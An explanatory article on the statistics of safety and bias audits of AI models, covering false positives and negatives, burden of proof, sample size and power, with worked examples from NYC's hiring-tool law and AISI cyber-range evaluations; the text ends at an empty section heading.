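# False positives, false negatives and sample size in safety audits of large AI models

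## What a safety audit tests and how it can be wrong

A safety audit of a large language model is a systematic check of whether the model meets a requirement, which may come from a law or from the developer's own claims about the product. (A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to written prompts.) Developers audit their own models before release, and some hire outside firms to do it. Regulators, journalists and academics also run audits, without a contract with the developer.

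An auditor cannot read every reply a model will ever give, so the auditor infers the model's general behavior from a finite sample. This inference can produce a false positive, which reports a problem the model does not have, or a false negative, which misses a problem it does have. How often each error occurs depends on the number of replies sampled and on whether the auditor assumes, until the evidence overturns it, that the model complies or that it does not. Auditors often leave this assumption unstated.

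### One audit, from prompt to count

Suppose a regulator considers a chatbot acceptable if at most 1 in 1,000 of its replies are harmful, and unacceptable if at least 1 in 100 are. If the rate is between these limits, the regulator would accept either verdict.

The auditor draws a prompt at random from a population of prompts, such as the questions people send to a medical advice service. The model's reply is usually random too, because the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and the software around it usually picks one at random using these probabilities. The same question can therefore get a refusal one minute and dangerous instructions the next. A judge, either a person or another program, then labels the reply harmful or harmless. Judges make mistakes, and collecting more replies doesn't correct them, but for now we assume that the labels are right. The auditor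 repeats this with a newly drawn prompt each time until there are n labelled replies, then counts the number of harmful ones, k.

The quantity the auditor wants is the harm rate, p: the probability that one reply, drawn under the audit's stated conditions, is harmful. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give a convenient notation for it. They are computer scientists who set out to connect the statistics of auditing with legal procedure, and they describe a model as a function f that maps each input x to a probability distribution over outputs. In those terms the harm rate averages over two lotteries, the one that picks the prompt and the one that picks the reply:

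p = Pr(y is harmful), with x drawn from the prompt population and y drawn from f(x).

So the harm rate p depends on both the model and the population of prompts. A chatbot may have a harm rate of 1 in 5,000 on ordinary medical questions and 1 in 20 on prompts written to break its safeguards, and an audit on one population doesn't measure the harm rate on the other. Also, p doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt has the same harm rate as a model that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

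If the trials are independent and p stays fixed, the count follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(k harmful replies in n) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of n. Take a model with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 100 and audit it with 1,000 replies. On average the auditor will count ten harmful ones. But only about one such audit in eight will count exactly ten, and about 96% of them will land somewhere between 4 and 16. An auditor who counts 6 on Monday and 13 on Tuesday has learned nothing about a change in the model, because both counts are ordinary results for the same p. The better model, with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, shows the same scatter on a smaller scale. In 1,000 replies it gives no harmful reply 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, two 18% of the time, and three or more in the remaining 8%.

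An acceptable model and an unacceptable one can therefore produce the same count. Three harmful replies in 1,000 could come from either, so the auditor needs a rule for what to conclude from that count.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for choosing between two claims using random data. They write the requirement as a function g of the model f and call the model compliant when g(f) ≤ 0. For the chatbot, the requirement is the acceptable limit, so g(f) = p − 0.001.

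The notation also covers requirements other than limits on harm rates. For group fairness, g(f) can be the gap between the rates at which a tool selects members of two groups, minus the largest gap allowed. For worst-case harm, g(f) is the greatest harm the model does on any input in some set, minus the most harm allowed. Worst-case harm is much harder to audit by sampling. A random sample of prompts estimates an average well, but a sample without harmful replies gives no upper limit on the harm from the worst prompt in the set.

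A test treats its two claims unequally. The null hypothesis is the statement that the auditor keeps unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Two probabilities then describe how well the test works:

- The significance level, alpha, is a bound that the auditor sets in advance on the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Statisticians call that mistake a type I error.
- Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false by a stated amount. The opposite mistake, keeping a false null hypothesis, is a type II error, and its probability is one minus the power.

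Cen and Alur break the test into four parts, and each of them is something an audit report ought to state.

The evidence is whatever the auditor has to go on, here n labelled replies. The decision rule turns the evidence into a verdict. For independent replies a sensible rule is a cut-off, such as "report a breach if k is 4 or more", since a higher count always points towards a higher harm rate. The tolerance, in Cen and Alur's usage, is the false-positive rate that the auditor is prepared to accept, and among the rules that respect it the auditor looks for the one that catches the most real breaches. (Their term can mislead. The accepted error rate is alpha. "Tolerance" is more useful as a name for the amount of harm that the null hypothesis allows, which in the example is 1 in 1,000 and has nothing to do with alpha.)

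The fourth part, the statistical model, is the set of assumptions about how the system produced the evidence. For the chatbot, these are that the prompts come independently from a known population and that p stays constant during the audit. Cen and Alur point out that neither error rate is defined without such assumptions. If the auditor sends 1,000 near-copies of one question, the formula above will still produce a number, but it will have little to do with the chance of a wrong verdict.

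A test has no single power, so the definition of power has to include a "stated amount". Power depends on the sample size and on the effect size, which is the distance between the truth and the null hypothesis. In *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026) explain why this makes it hard to plan privacy audits, which check whether an algorithm's outputs leak information about individuals in its data. Researchers commonly fix the significance level at 5% and aim for a power of, say, 80%, but a privacy auditor doesn't know the effect size, because the purpose of the audit is to find it. Kutta and colleagues report that privacy auditors protect themselves by oversampling, often using 100 to 1,000 times the theoretical minimum number of samples.

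Setting two limits solves part of this problem for the chatbot's auditor. The auditor still doesn't know p, but can compute the power at 1 in 100, the rate the regulator has said the audit must not miss. A model with a rate of 1 in 900 also exceeds the acceptable limit, and the regulator has accepted that the audit will nearly always miss it.

### Two presumptions, two tables of errors

Nothing in the mathematics says which claim should be the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur set out both options. Under a presumption of compliance the auditor takes it that the model meets the requirement and has to prove a breach:

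H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 against H₁: g(f) > 0.

Under a presumption of non-compliance the hypotheses change places, and the evidence has to prove that the model complies:

J₀: g(f) > 0 against J₁: g(f) ≤ 0.

For the chatbot, the null hypothesis under the presumption of compliance is p ≤ 0.001. Under the presumption of non-compliance it is p ≥ 0.01, since the claim that the evidence has to defeat is that the model is unacceptable. (Cen and Alur use a single g for both tests. The example has two limits because no feasible sample can tell a harm rate just below a limit from one just above it.)

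The swap changes which mistake alpha controls. Under a presumption of compliance:

| | Auditor keeps the null hypothesis and reports no breach | Auditor rejects the null hypothesis and reports a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Model complies** | Correct | False positive (type I error): at most alpha, whatever the sample size |
| **Model does not comply** | False negative (type II error): shrinks as data grow | Correct, with probability equal to the power |

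Under a presumption of non-compliance:

| | Auditor keeps the null hypothesis and withholds a pass | Auditor rejects the null hypothesis and passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model complies** | False positive (type II error): shrinks as data grow | Correct, with probability equal to the power |
| **Model does not comply** | Correct | False negative (type I error): at most alpha, whatever the sample size |

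In both tables, "false positive" means an alarm about a model that is fine. The meaning of "Type I error" depends on which null hypothesis the auditor chose. If an audit report gives "a 5% error rate" without naming the null hypothesis, the reader can't tell whether 5% is the limit on false alarms or on missed dangers.

The auditor fixes alpha before collecting anything and moves the cut-off to respect it. The other error gets whatever protection the data can pay for. With alpha at 5%, the binomial formula gives these figures for the chatbot:

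| Presumption | Replies (n) | Rule | Chance of failing a model at 1 in 1,000 (false positive) | Chance of passing a model at 1 in 100 (false negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 100 | Report a breach if k ≥ 2 | 0.5% | 73.6% |
| Compliance | 1,000 | Report a breach if k ≥ 4 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Non-compliance | 100 | No count is low enough to pass | 100% | 0% |
| Non-compliance | 1,000 | Pass if k ≤ 4 | 0.4% | 2.9% |

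With 1,000 replies, the two presumptions hardly differ in practice, and both errors are rare. With 100 replies, the unacceptable model passes almost three times in four under a presumption of compliance, while no model can pass under a presumption of non-compliance. An unacceptable model produces 100 harmless replies in a row 37% of the time, so even a rule that required a perfect record would exceed the 5% limit on passing such models.

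In the table, a count of exactly four harmful replies in 1,000 leads to a reported breach under one presumption and a pass under the other. These results are compatible because the two tests use different limits. Four harmful replies are strong evidence that the model's rate is above 1 in 1,000 and below 1 in 100, so the rate is probably between the two limits.

### Who gains from little evidence

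Cen and Alur care about the null hypothesis mainly because they read it as the counterpart of a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to reject it as the burden of proof. That burden affects how the developer behaves, since the developer usually controls how much the auditor gets to see.

Under a presumption of compliance, the auditor or regulator bears the burden of proof, and a model is judged compliant if no evidence arrives. The table above shows that a chatbot that gives a harmful reply once in 100 is almost certain to fail when tested on 1,000 replies but will probably pass when tested on 100. Its developer therefore benefits from supplying as few replies as the rules permit. A developer with a safe model has no particular reason to supply more, because that model passes at least 98% of the time with either sample size.

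A presumption of non-compliance reverses the developer's incentive. A good model is certain to fail if the auditor has only 100 replies, but almost certain to pass with 1,000. The developer therefore wants the auditor to have the larger sample and has reason to pay for it.

This argument is about the quantity of evidence. A developer who has to prove compliance wants plenty of evidence but also wants it to look good, so reversing the presumption doesn't stop the developer from selecting easy prompts. Cen and Alur argue separately that auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs without seeing its internal workings. With that access, auditors can draw their own prompts instead of depending on the developer's examples, and are limited mainly by the cost of queries.

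Cen and Alur leave the choice between presuming compliance and presuming non-compliance to the context, and suggest presuming non-compliance where the auditor's burden would otherwise be too heavy. The case for making the developer prove compliance seems strong for a decision on whether to release a model that could do serious harm. The audit then puts a fixed limit on the probability of passing a dangerous model, and the developer is normally the party best able to produce more replies. A regulator who wants to fine a company for a past breach has good reason to presume compliance, because the fixed limit then applies to the probability of finding an innocent company at fault. The drawback of presuming non-compliance is that a short audit holds back good models along with bad ones.

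### Why "no breach found" does not confirm compliance

When compliance is the null hypothesis and an audit finds too little evidence to reject it, the auditor reports "no breach found", which readers tend to take to mean "the model complies". The data may not support that conclusion. Suppose an auditor collects 100 replies and all are harmless. A model at the acceptable limit would produce this result 90% of the time, and one at the unacceptable limit would produce it 37% of the time. The result favours the better model by a factor of about two and a half, which is some evidence of compliance but too little to certify a dangerous product.

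A hypothesis test measures how surprising the data would be if the null hypothesis were true, not how strongly the data support that hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, the data may be unsurprising because the model is safe or because the sample was too small to show that it isn't. Cen and Alur note that a result can be statistically significant against a null hypothesis, but no result can be a statistically significant confirmation of one.

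They point out a problem with any rule that orders auditors to collect data until an audit is "statistically significant". If the null hypothesis is that the system complies, and it does comply, every rejection would be a false alarm. An auditor who followed the rule exactly would therefore stop only after wrongly rejecting compliance.

To claim compliance with a known error rate, the auditor has to take "the harm rate is 1 in 100 or more" as the null hypothesis and claim compliance only after rejecting it. Equivalently, the auditor can compute an upper confidence bound from the data, a value that falls below the true harm rate with at most a stated probability, and claim compliance only if that bound is below 1 in 100.

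### A law without a null hypothesis

Cen and Alur take their running example from the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). The law forbids employers and employment agencies to screen people with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year and a summary of the results is public. These tools are mostly scoring and ranking systems rather than chatbots, but the auditor faces the same problem when estimating selection rates instead of harm rates.

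Cen and Alur are right that no null hypothesis is stated, either in the law or in the city's implementing rule, but they overstate the law's demand for a statistically significant audit. The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that includes testing for disparate impact (unequal outcomes between groups by race, ethnicity or sex), and it does not use the words "statistically significant". Those words come from the implementing rule, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), where they are part of a condition for an exception. Auditors must normally use historical data from the tool's real use, but they may use test data if "insufficient historical data is available to conduct a statistically significant bias audit".

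The rule doesn't define the phrase. One of its examples treats six months of an agency's data as too little, and another treats three years of an employer's data as enough, but neither gives the number of applicants. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, says the city has set no specific requirement for statistical significance and leaves the auditor to judge whether there is enough data.

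The rule precisely defines the calculation. For each group, the auditor computes a selection rate or, for tools that give scores, a scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the "impact ratio". No value of the ratio counts as a pass or a fail, and the department adds in its answers that the law requires no specific action on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. In Cen and Alur's terms, the city has specified most of the evidence but not the decision rule, the error rate or the statistical model.

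The department has also left employers some room to decide how much evidence there is. It sets no minimum period for the historical data and asks only that the audit explain any restriction to a particular region or time span. Auditors may not infer an applicant's race or sex, so the calculations leave out people who didn't state them. Cen and Alur observe that if the implied presumption is that the tool is fair, employers do best to release very little. But the rule requires the published summary to give the number of applicants in each group, so outsiders can at least see how little data there is.

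New York City's law on AI hiring tools remained in effect as of August 2026, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its compliance reviews. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

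An example in the city's own rule shows how an audit's conclusion would depend on the missing null hypothesis. A tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the 76 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82. If the null hypothesis is that the tool treats men and women alike, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 28% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples. The auditor would then report no proof of bias. If the null hypothesis is instead that the tool favours men by ten percentage points or more, the observed gap of 9.6 points can't rule it out, and the auditor would report that the tool hasn't been shown to be fair. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, the ratio would still be 0.82, but a tool that treated men and women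 alike would produce a gap at least this wide in only about one in 10,000 samples.

The same example also splits the applicants by sex and ethnicity together, into groups as small as four. Two of the four women in the Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander group score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.67. One more woman above the median would have raised the ratio to 1.00, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.33. The rule lets an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four women are 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so their ratio stays in.

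## Why missed problems become rarer as samples are added

When the auditor presumes compliance, checking 1,000 replies instead of 100 cuts the chance of passing the unacceptable chatbot from 74% to 1%, while the false alarm rate stays below the 5% limit. This happens because of how the auditor sets the cut-off.

### The exact binomial test

As before, the acceptable limit is 1 in 1,000 and alpha is 5%, and the auditor reports a breach if the count k reaches some cut-off c. To find c, the auditor imagines a model exactly at the acceptable limit, because no other compliant model sets off as many false alarms, and uses the binomial formula to work out how often that model would reach each possible cut-off. The auditor then picks

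c = the smallest whole number for which Pr(k ≥ c), with p = 0.001, is at most 0.05.

A smaller c would break the 5% limit, and a larger one would miss more bad models than the limit requires. This procedure is the exact binomial test. ("Exact" because it adds up the binomial probabilities themselves. Many textbook tests use a bell curve instead, which fits badly when the expected count is one or less.)

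In an audit of 300 replies, a model at the acceptable limit gives at least one harmful reply 25.9% of the time, so a cut-off of 1 is far too low. It gives two or more 3.7% of the time, so the cut-off is 2. With 600 replies, it gives two or more 12.2% of the time and three or more 2.3% of the time, so the cut-off is 3. With 1,000 replies, it gives three or more 8.0% of the time and four or more 1.9% of the time, so the cut-off is 4.

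To find the false negative rate, the auditor uses the same formula with p = 0.01 and adds up the probabilities of the counts below the cut-off. In 300 replies, an unacceptable model gives no harmful reply 4.9% of the time and exactly one 14.9% of the time, so the audit misses it 19.8% of the time.

| Replies (n) | Report a breach if | Cut-off as a share of replies | False positives at 1 in 1,000 | False negatives at 1 in 100 |
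|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | k ≥ 2 | 0.67% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| 600 | k ≥ 3 | 0.50% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | k ≥ 4 | 0.40% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The falling share in the third column drives the false negatives down. About 1% of the unacceptable model's replies are harmful on average at any sample size, and the scatter around that 1% shrinks as replies accumulate. Meanwhile, the cut-off moves away from 1% and towards 0.1%. At 10,000 replies, the cut-off is 16 harmful replies, or 0.16%, and an unacceptable model essentially never scores that low by chance.

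Statisticians call a test consistent against a given harm rate if, with alpha fixed, its power at that rate approaches 100% as the sample grows. The exact binomial test is consistent against every rate above 1 in 1,000, even one as close as 1 in 900. But an auditor can't tell from consistency alone how many replies are needed to reach high power.

The false-positive rate at the limit does not steadily fall as replies are added. It falls in the table only because of the three sample sizes chosen, and at 10,000 replies it is back up to 4.9%. The test only keeps the rate below 5%, provided the auditor fixes n in advance and doesn't stop early because of the first replies.

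### Why one more reply can lower the power

Counts are whole numbers, so the cut-off rises in whole steps. With 355 replies, a model at the acceptable limit gives two or more harmful replies 4.98% of the time, so the auditor can keep the cut-off at 2. With 356 replies the figure is 5.01%, and the auditor has to raise the cut-off to 3. That one extra reply reduces the power to detect a model that gives 1 harmful reply in 100 from 87% to 69%. The auditor hasn't lost any information, because the false-positive rate also drops, from almost 5% to 0.6%, which is well below the permitted 5%.

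An auditor planning for 80% power will find that 299 replies is the smallest sample that gives it. But if the final sample is slightly larger than planned, say 360 replies, the power is below 80% again.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, guard against this in an audit they call IRIS. IRIS checks whether a gateway, a service that passes customers' requests on to other companies' models, uses the model it advertises or sends some requests to a cheaper one. The auditor counts replies that look untypical of the advertised model and sets the cut-off with the exact binomial rule. The auditor then plans the smallest number of queries for which the power meets its target at that number and at every larger one. For the chatbot, this requirement raises the number of replies from 299 to 427.

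### Trading one error for the other

With n fixed, the auditor can still move the cut-off, but any move that lowers one error rate raises the other.

| Report a breach if | False positives, n = 300 | False negatives, n = 300 | False positives, n = 1,000 | False negatives, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k ≥ 1 | 25.9% | 4.9% | 63.2% | 0.004% |
| k ≥ 2 | 3.7% | 19.8% | 26.4% | 0.05% |
| k ≥ 3 | 0.4% | 42.2% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
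| k ≥ 4 | 0.03% | 64.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| k ≥ 5 | 0.002% | 81.6% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

With 300 replies, no cut-off keeps both the false-alarm rate and the missed-problem rate under 5%, but with 1,000 replies, two of the cut-offs do. An audit team can always miss fewer problems by lowering the cut-off, but it will then raise more false alarms. Only more data, or more informative data, reduces both errors together.

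Kutta and colleagues audit a definition of privacy that compares an algorithm's outputs with and without a change to one record in its data. The definition uses a curve showing the smallest possible false-negative rate for each false-positive rate. The higher the curve, the harder it is to tell the two cases apart. The algorithm counts as private if its curve stays above a specified one, so that nobody can reliably detect the change.

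### How fast the misses disappear

The Chernoff–Stein lemma, a classical result in testing theory, gives the speed at which false negatives vanish. It says that if alpha stays fixed and the auditor uses the best available test, the false-negative rate eventually falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−nD). For harm rates p₀ (acceptable) and p₁ (unacceptable), the exponent is

D = p₀ ln(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)).

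This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two cases. It measures how much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, one reply from the acceptable model gives on average against the claim that the model is unacceptable. An unacceptable model escapes a large audit only if about 0.1% of its sampled replies happen to be harmful, as expected from the acceptable model, instead of 1%. This becomes less likely with every further reply sampled.

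For the chatbot, D is 0.00674, so each additional 342 replies eventually divide the false-negative rate by ten. A stricter alpha raises the false-negative rate at any given n, but it doesn't change the exponent because alpha doesn't appear in the formula.

In small audits, the false-negative rate falls more slowly than the lemma's limiting rate. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 replies reduces it from 1.0% to about 0.007%, a factor of about 150, whereas the limiting rate would give a factor of about 845. This is because the cut-off at these sample sizes is still well above 0.1%, so an unacceptable model can pass without its results exactly matching those expected from the acceptable one.

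The gap between the two rates matters far more than anything else the auditor has to plan for:

| True harm rate | D | Extra replies that eventually divide false negatives by ten | Replies for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00674 | 342 | about 300 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.000307 | about 7,500 | about 9,000 |
| 1 in 900 | 0.0000058 | about 400,000 | about 520,000 |

When the gap is small, D is roughly (p₁ − p₀)²/(2p₀), so halving the gap quadruples the replies needed.

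The chatbot's auditor can compute D because the regulator has named both rates. Zhang and colleagues don't know how different a gateway's substitute model will look, so they use a small pilot to estimate how fast the error falls. They run the test with up to four queries at a time on models whose identity they know, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the error, and extend the line to the error rate they want. This extrapolation is slightly optimistic, so they use the pessimistic end of a confidence range for the slope. In one experiment, they set the number of queries separately for each pair of models and reached the target reliability on 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when they used the same number for every pair at the same total budget.

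### Comparing two models

Developers also often claim that a new model is safer than the old one. To test this claim, an auditor needs enough prompts to detect the difference between, for example, a harm rate of 1% in the old model and 0.5% in the new one.

The auditor sends n separately drawn prompts to each model and takes the difference between the two observed rates. This difference varies from audit to audit with variance v/n, where

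v = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

The null hypothesis is that the new model is no better. To hold false positives at alpha, the auditor claims an improvement only if the observed difference exceeds z_α standard errors, that is z_α√(v/n), where z_α is the point that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability alpha. If the true difference is δ, the observed differences scatter around δ, and a false negative happens when one lands below the cut-off. To keep the probability of that at β, the true difference must be z_β standard errors above the cut-off:

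δ = (z_α + z_β) √(v/n), and therefore n = (z_α + z_β)² v / δ².

For a one-sided test at 5% with 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842. With v = 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875 and δ = 0.005, the test needs about 3,680 prompts per model. A two-sided test, which would also detect a change for the worse, needs about 4,670. Checking a single model against fixed limits of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 took about 300. The comparison needs more prompts because both rates are uncertain and the gap between them is smaller relative to the scatter.

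*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, gives 3,679 for the same calculation. Kaur also simulated the comparison for eight widely used evaluation suites, 8,000 times at each setting. The power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 14.9% for the smallest suite, XSTest (250 prompts), to 59.3% for the largest, SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). It was 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts) and 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts), two popular collections of harmful requests. A developer who halved a 1% harm rate and checked the result on AdvBench would therefore find no significant improvement more than three-quarters of the time.

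The formula above gives power of 16%, 24% and 59% for 250, 520 and 2,100 prompts, close to Kaur's simulations. Kaur uses only the size of each suite. The harm rates are assumptions, and Kaur says that published estimates for leading models are sparse. The smallest and largest suites don't measure harmful replies. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The power figures are best read as a warning about samples of a few hundred prompts. They also depend on the assumed rate, and for a more common kind of harm, with a rate that falls from 8% to 4%, the formula gives a requirement of only about 430 prompts per model. At those rates, half of the eight suites have adequate power in Kaur's simulations.

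Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each question. If the models tend to do badly on the same questions, the estimated average difference varies less than it would if each model had its own questions, so fewer questions are needed. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a third, and about 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power in a two-sided test.

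How much this helps a safety audit depends on how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose each model always fails on certain prompts and never on others, and the new model fails on half of the prompts that the old one fails on. The variance v then drops to 0.004975, and by the formula the auditor needs only about 1,230 shared prompts, a third of the earlier number. If each model instead fails at random, with the same probability on every prompt, no prompt is harder than another and the auditor still needs 3,680.

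Asking each question several times can also help, because it averages out the randomness in the replies. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest difference the evaluator can reliably detect from about 13 percentage points to about 7.5. Further repeats help less and less, because they don't reduce the randomness that comes from the choice of questions.

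### Three runs in ten against six in ten

Some tests are so expensive that an evaluator can afford only a handful of trials. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed this range in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

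The apparent doubling of the completion rate does not establish an improvement on this range. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. Overlapping intervals don't settle whether the rates differ, so it's better to test the difference directly. Under Fisher's exact test, if both checkpoints had the same completion rate, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference (by Newcombe's method, which suits small samples) runs from 12 percentage points in the earlier checkpoint's favour to 60 in the newer one's.

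With ten attempts per checkpoint and three completions by the older one, the newer one would have needed nine completions for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The sample-size formula gives about 40 attempts per checkpoint to detect a real rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60% with 80% power.

AISI has other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger. It completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before. A single completion proves that a model can do something, whatever its success rate. Showing that the newer checkpoint is more *likely* to complete Cooling Tower than the earlier one requires comparing their success rates. Even if the earlier checkpoint failed all ten of its attempts, the p-value would be 21%, meaning that a result at least this extreme would have a 21% probability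 if the two success rates were equal. AISI also records how many steps each attempt completes, and the earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 on The Last Ones. Analysing steps would extract more information from ten attempts than counting complete successes.

These data are as compatible with an increase of 60 points as with a small decrease, so the 37% does not establish that nothing changed. For a dangerous capability, a false negative is worse than a false positive, and ten attempts per checkpoint are too few for the result to be reassuring.

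### Should the false-positive limit stay at 5% in large audits?

Small audits with a fixed alpha miss too much, but some statisticians think large ones reject the null hypothesis too readily. Pericchi and Pereira (2013), in *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels*, describe an experimenter who wants to know whether a quantity averages −1 (the null hypothesis) or +1, using measurements with a standard deviation of 3. Twenty measurements give a type I error rate of 5% and a type II error rate of 9.1%, which is a reasonable balance. With 100 measurements and alpha still at 5%, the type II error rate falls to 0.000026% and the cut-off for rejecting the null hypothesis falls to −0.51. The experimenter would then reject −1 in favour of +1 after observing an average of −0.5, which is much closer to −1.

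The chatbot's auditor has the same problem with 10,000 replies. The cut-off is then 16 harmful replies, an observed rate of 0.16%, so the auditor reports a breach at a rate far closer to the acceptable 0.1% than to the unacceptable 1%.

A related result is Lindley's paradox, which the statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1957. A result from a large sample can be statistically significant against a null hypothesis and still favour that hypothesis over the alternative. Pericchi and Pereira illustrate this with hypothetical trials in which patients say which of two treatments they prefer. In one trial 15 of 20 patients prefer treatment A, and in another 1,001,445 of 2,000,000 do. The p-value is 0.04 in both. But when "no preference" is compared with "some preference", the small trial favours a preference by about 2.4 to 1, and the large one favours no preference by about 220 to 1. If patients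 did prefer one treatment, a split as close as 50.07% to 49.93% would be unlikely.

The figure of 220 depends on what "some preference" means. Pericchi and Pereira spread the weight over all possible splits, so very little of it falls near 50.07%. Putting all the weight at exactly 50.07% would give odds of about 8 to 1 in the other direction. The practical complaint holds either way, because a difference of 0.07 percentage points doesn't matter to a doctor, even if a test detects it. Similarly, two versions of a chatbot will rarely have exactly equal harm rates, so an auditor whose null hypothesis is "no difference at all" will almost always find a difference, given enough replies.

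One reply to the objection is to widen the null hypothesis to cover every deviation too small to matter. Pericchi and Pereira do this themselves with an experiment on extrasensory perception, in which a supposedly gifted subject tried to influence a random stream of zeros and ones. Of 104,490,000 trials, 50.018% were successes, which gives a p-value of 0.0003 against an even split. If the null hypothesis instead allows anything within 0.03 percentage points of 50%, the data favour it by 169 to 1.

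The chatbot audit already has a tolerance, because its null hypothesis is a harm rate of "at most 1 in 1,000" rather than "never", so the 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a model exactly at the limit. A better model, with a harm rate of 1 in 2,000, sets off a false alarm in 1.0% of audits with 300 replies, 0.17% with 1,000 and 0.007% with 10,000. Both the fixed alpha and the growing sample help any model strictly inside the tolerance avoid a false alarm.

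With a million replies, the auditor would almost certainly report a breach by a model with a rate of 1.2 in 1,000, just over the limit of 1 in 1,000. That report is correct if the regulator means the limit as a hard legal one. If the regulator would accept 1.2 in 1,000, the limit is too low and needs to be raised before the audit starts.

The other reply is to give up the fixed alpha and weigh the two errors by their costs, an approach that Pericchi and Pereira take from the statistician Morris DeGroot. The auditor chooses the rule that minimises

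a × (false-positive rate) + b × (false-negative rate),

where a and b are the costs of the errors. For two fixed harm rates, the best rule is to work out how many times more probable the observed count is under the unacceptable rate than under the acceptable one, and to report a breach if this likelihood ratio exceeds a/b.

With equal costs, the chatbot's auditor would report a breach whenever more than 0.39% of replies are harmful. This gives cut-offs of 2, 3 and 4 for 300, 600 and 1,000 replies, exactly the ones the fixed 5% gave. The rules part company in larger audits. At 10,000 replies the equal-cost cut-off is 40 instead of 16, and both error rates are below one in a hundred billion. Keeping the cut-off at 16 would minimise cost only if a missed problem were more than 10²³ times as bad as a false alarm, counting only models at one limit or the other. (An auditor who also worries about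 models at 1 in 500 has a better reason to keep it low.)

According to *Adaptative significance levels in normal mean hypothesis testing* (2018), larger samples reduce both error rates when the auditor weighs errors by severity, but usually reduce only the type II rate when the significance level is fixed. In the example with averages of −1 and +1, Pericchi and Pereira calculate that a significance level of 5% with 20 measurements corresponds to 0.033% with 100.

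It is hard to agree on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Pericchi and Pereira suggest inferring this from the error rates planned for a well-designed small study. Kaur starts from the decision whether to deploy a model and also uses the prior odds, O₀, which are the odds that the model is unsafe before anybody tests it. If L is the harm from deploying an unsafe model divided by the harm from a needless delay, the developer should deploy only if the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O₀).

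If a missed problem is ten times as bad as a false alarm and the prior odds are even, the cut-off for 1,000 replies falls from 4 to 3, which gives a false-positive rate of 8.0% and a false-negative rate of 0.3%. For 300 replies, the cut-off falls from 2 to 1, and the auditor reports a breach for 26% of models that are exactly at the acceptable limit. If the developer then persuades the auditor that only one model in ten is unsafe, the cut-offs return to 4 for 1,000 replies and 2 for 300.

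That flexibility is useful for a developer's internal release decision, because the same company bears the loss from a delay and much of the loss from a mistake. It is much less suitable for a regulator's enforcement action. A company accused of a breach can check a promise that at most 5% of compliant models get flagged, but it can only argue about the values of L and O₀. A regulator who wants to make that promise and expects very large samples can lower alpha in advance, for example to 1% for audits of 1,000 replies or more. At 1,000 replies, this raises the cut-off from 4 to 5.

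## Keeping the false-positive rate at every sample size

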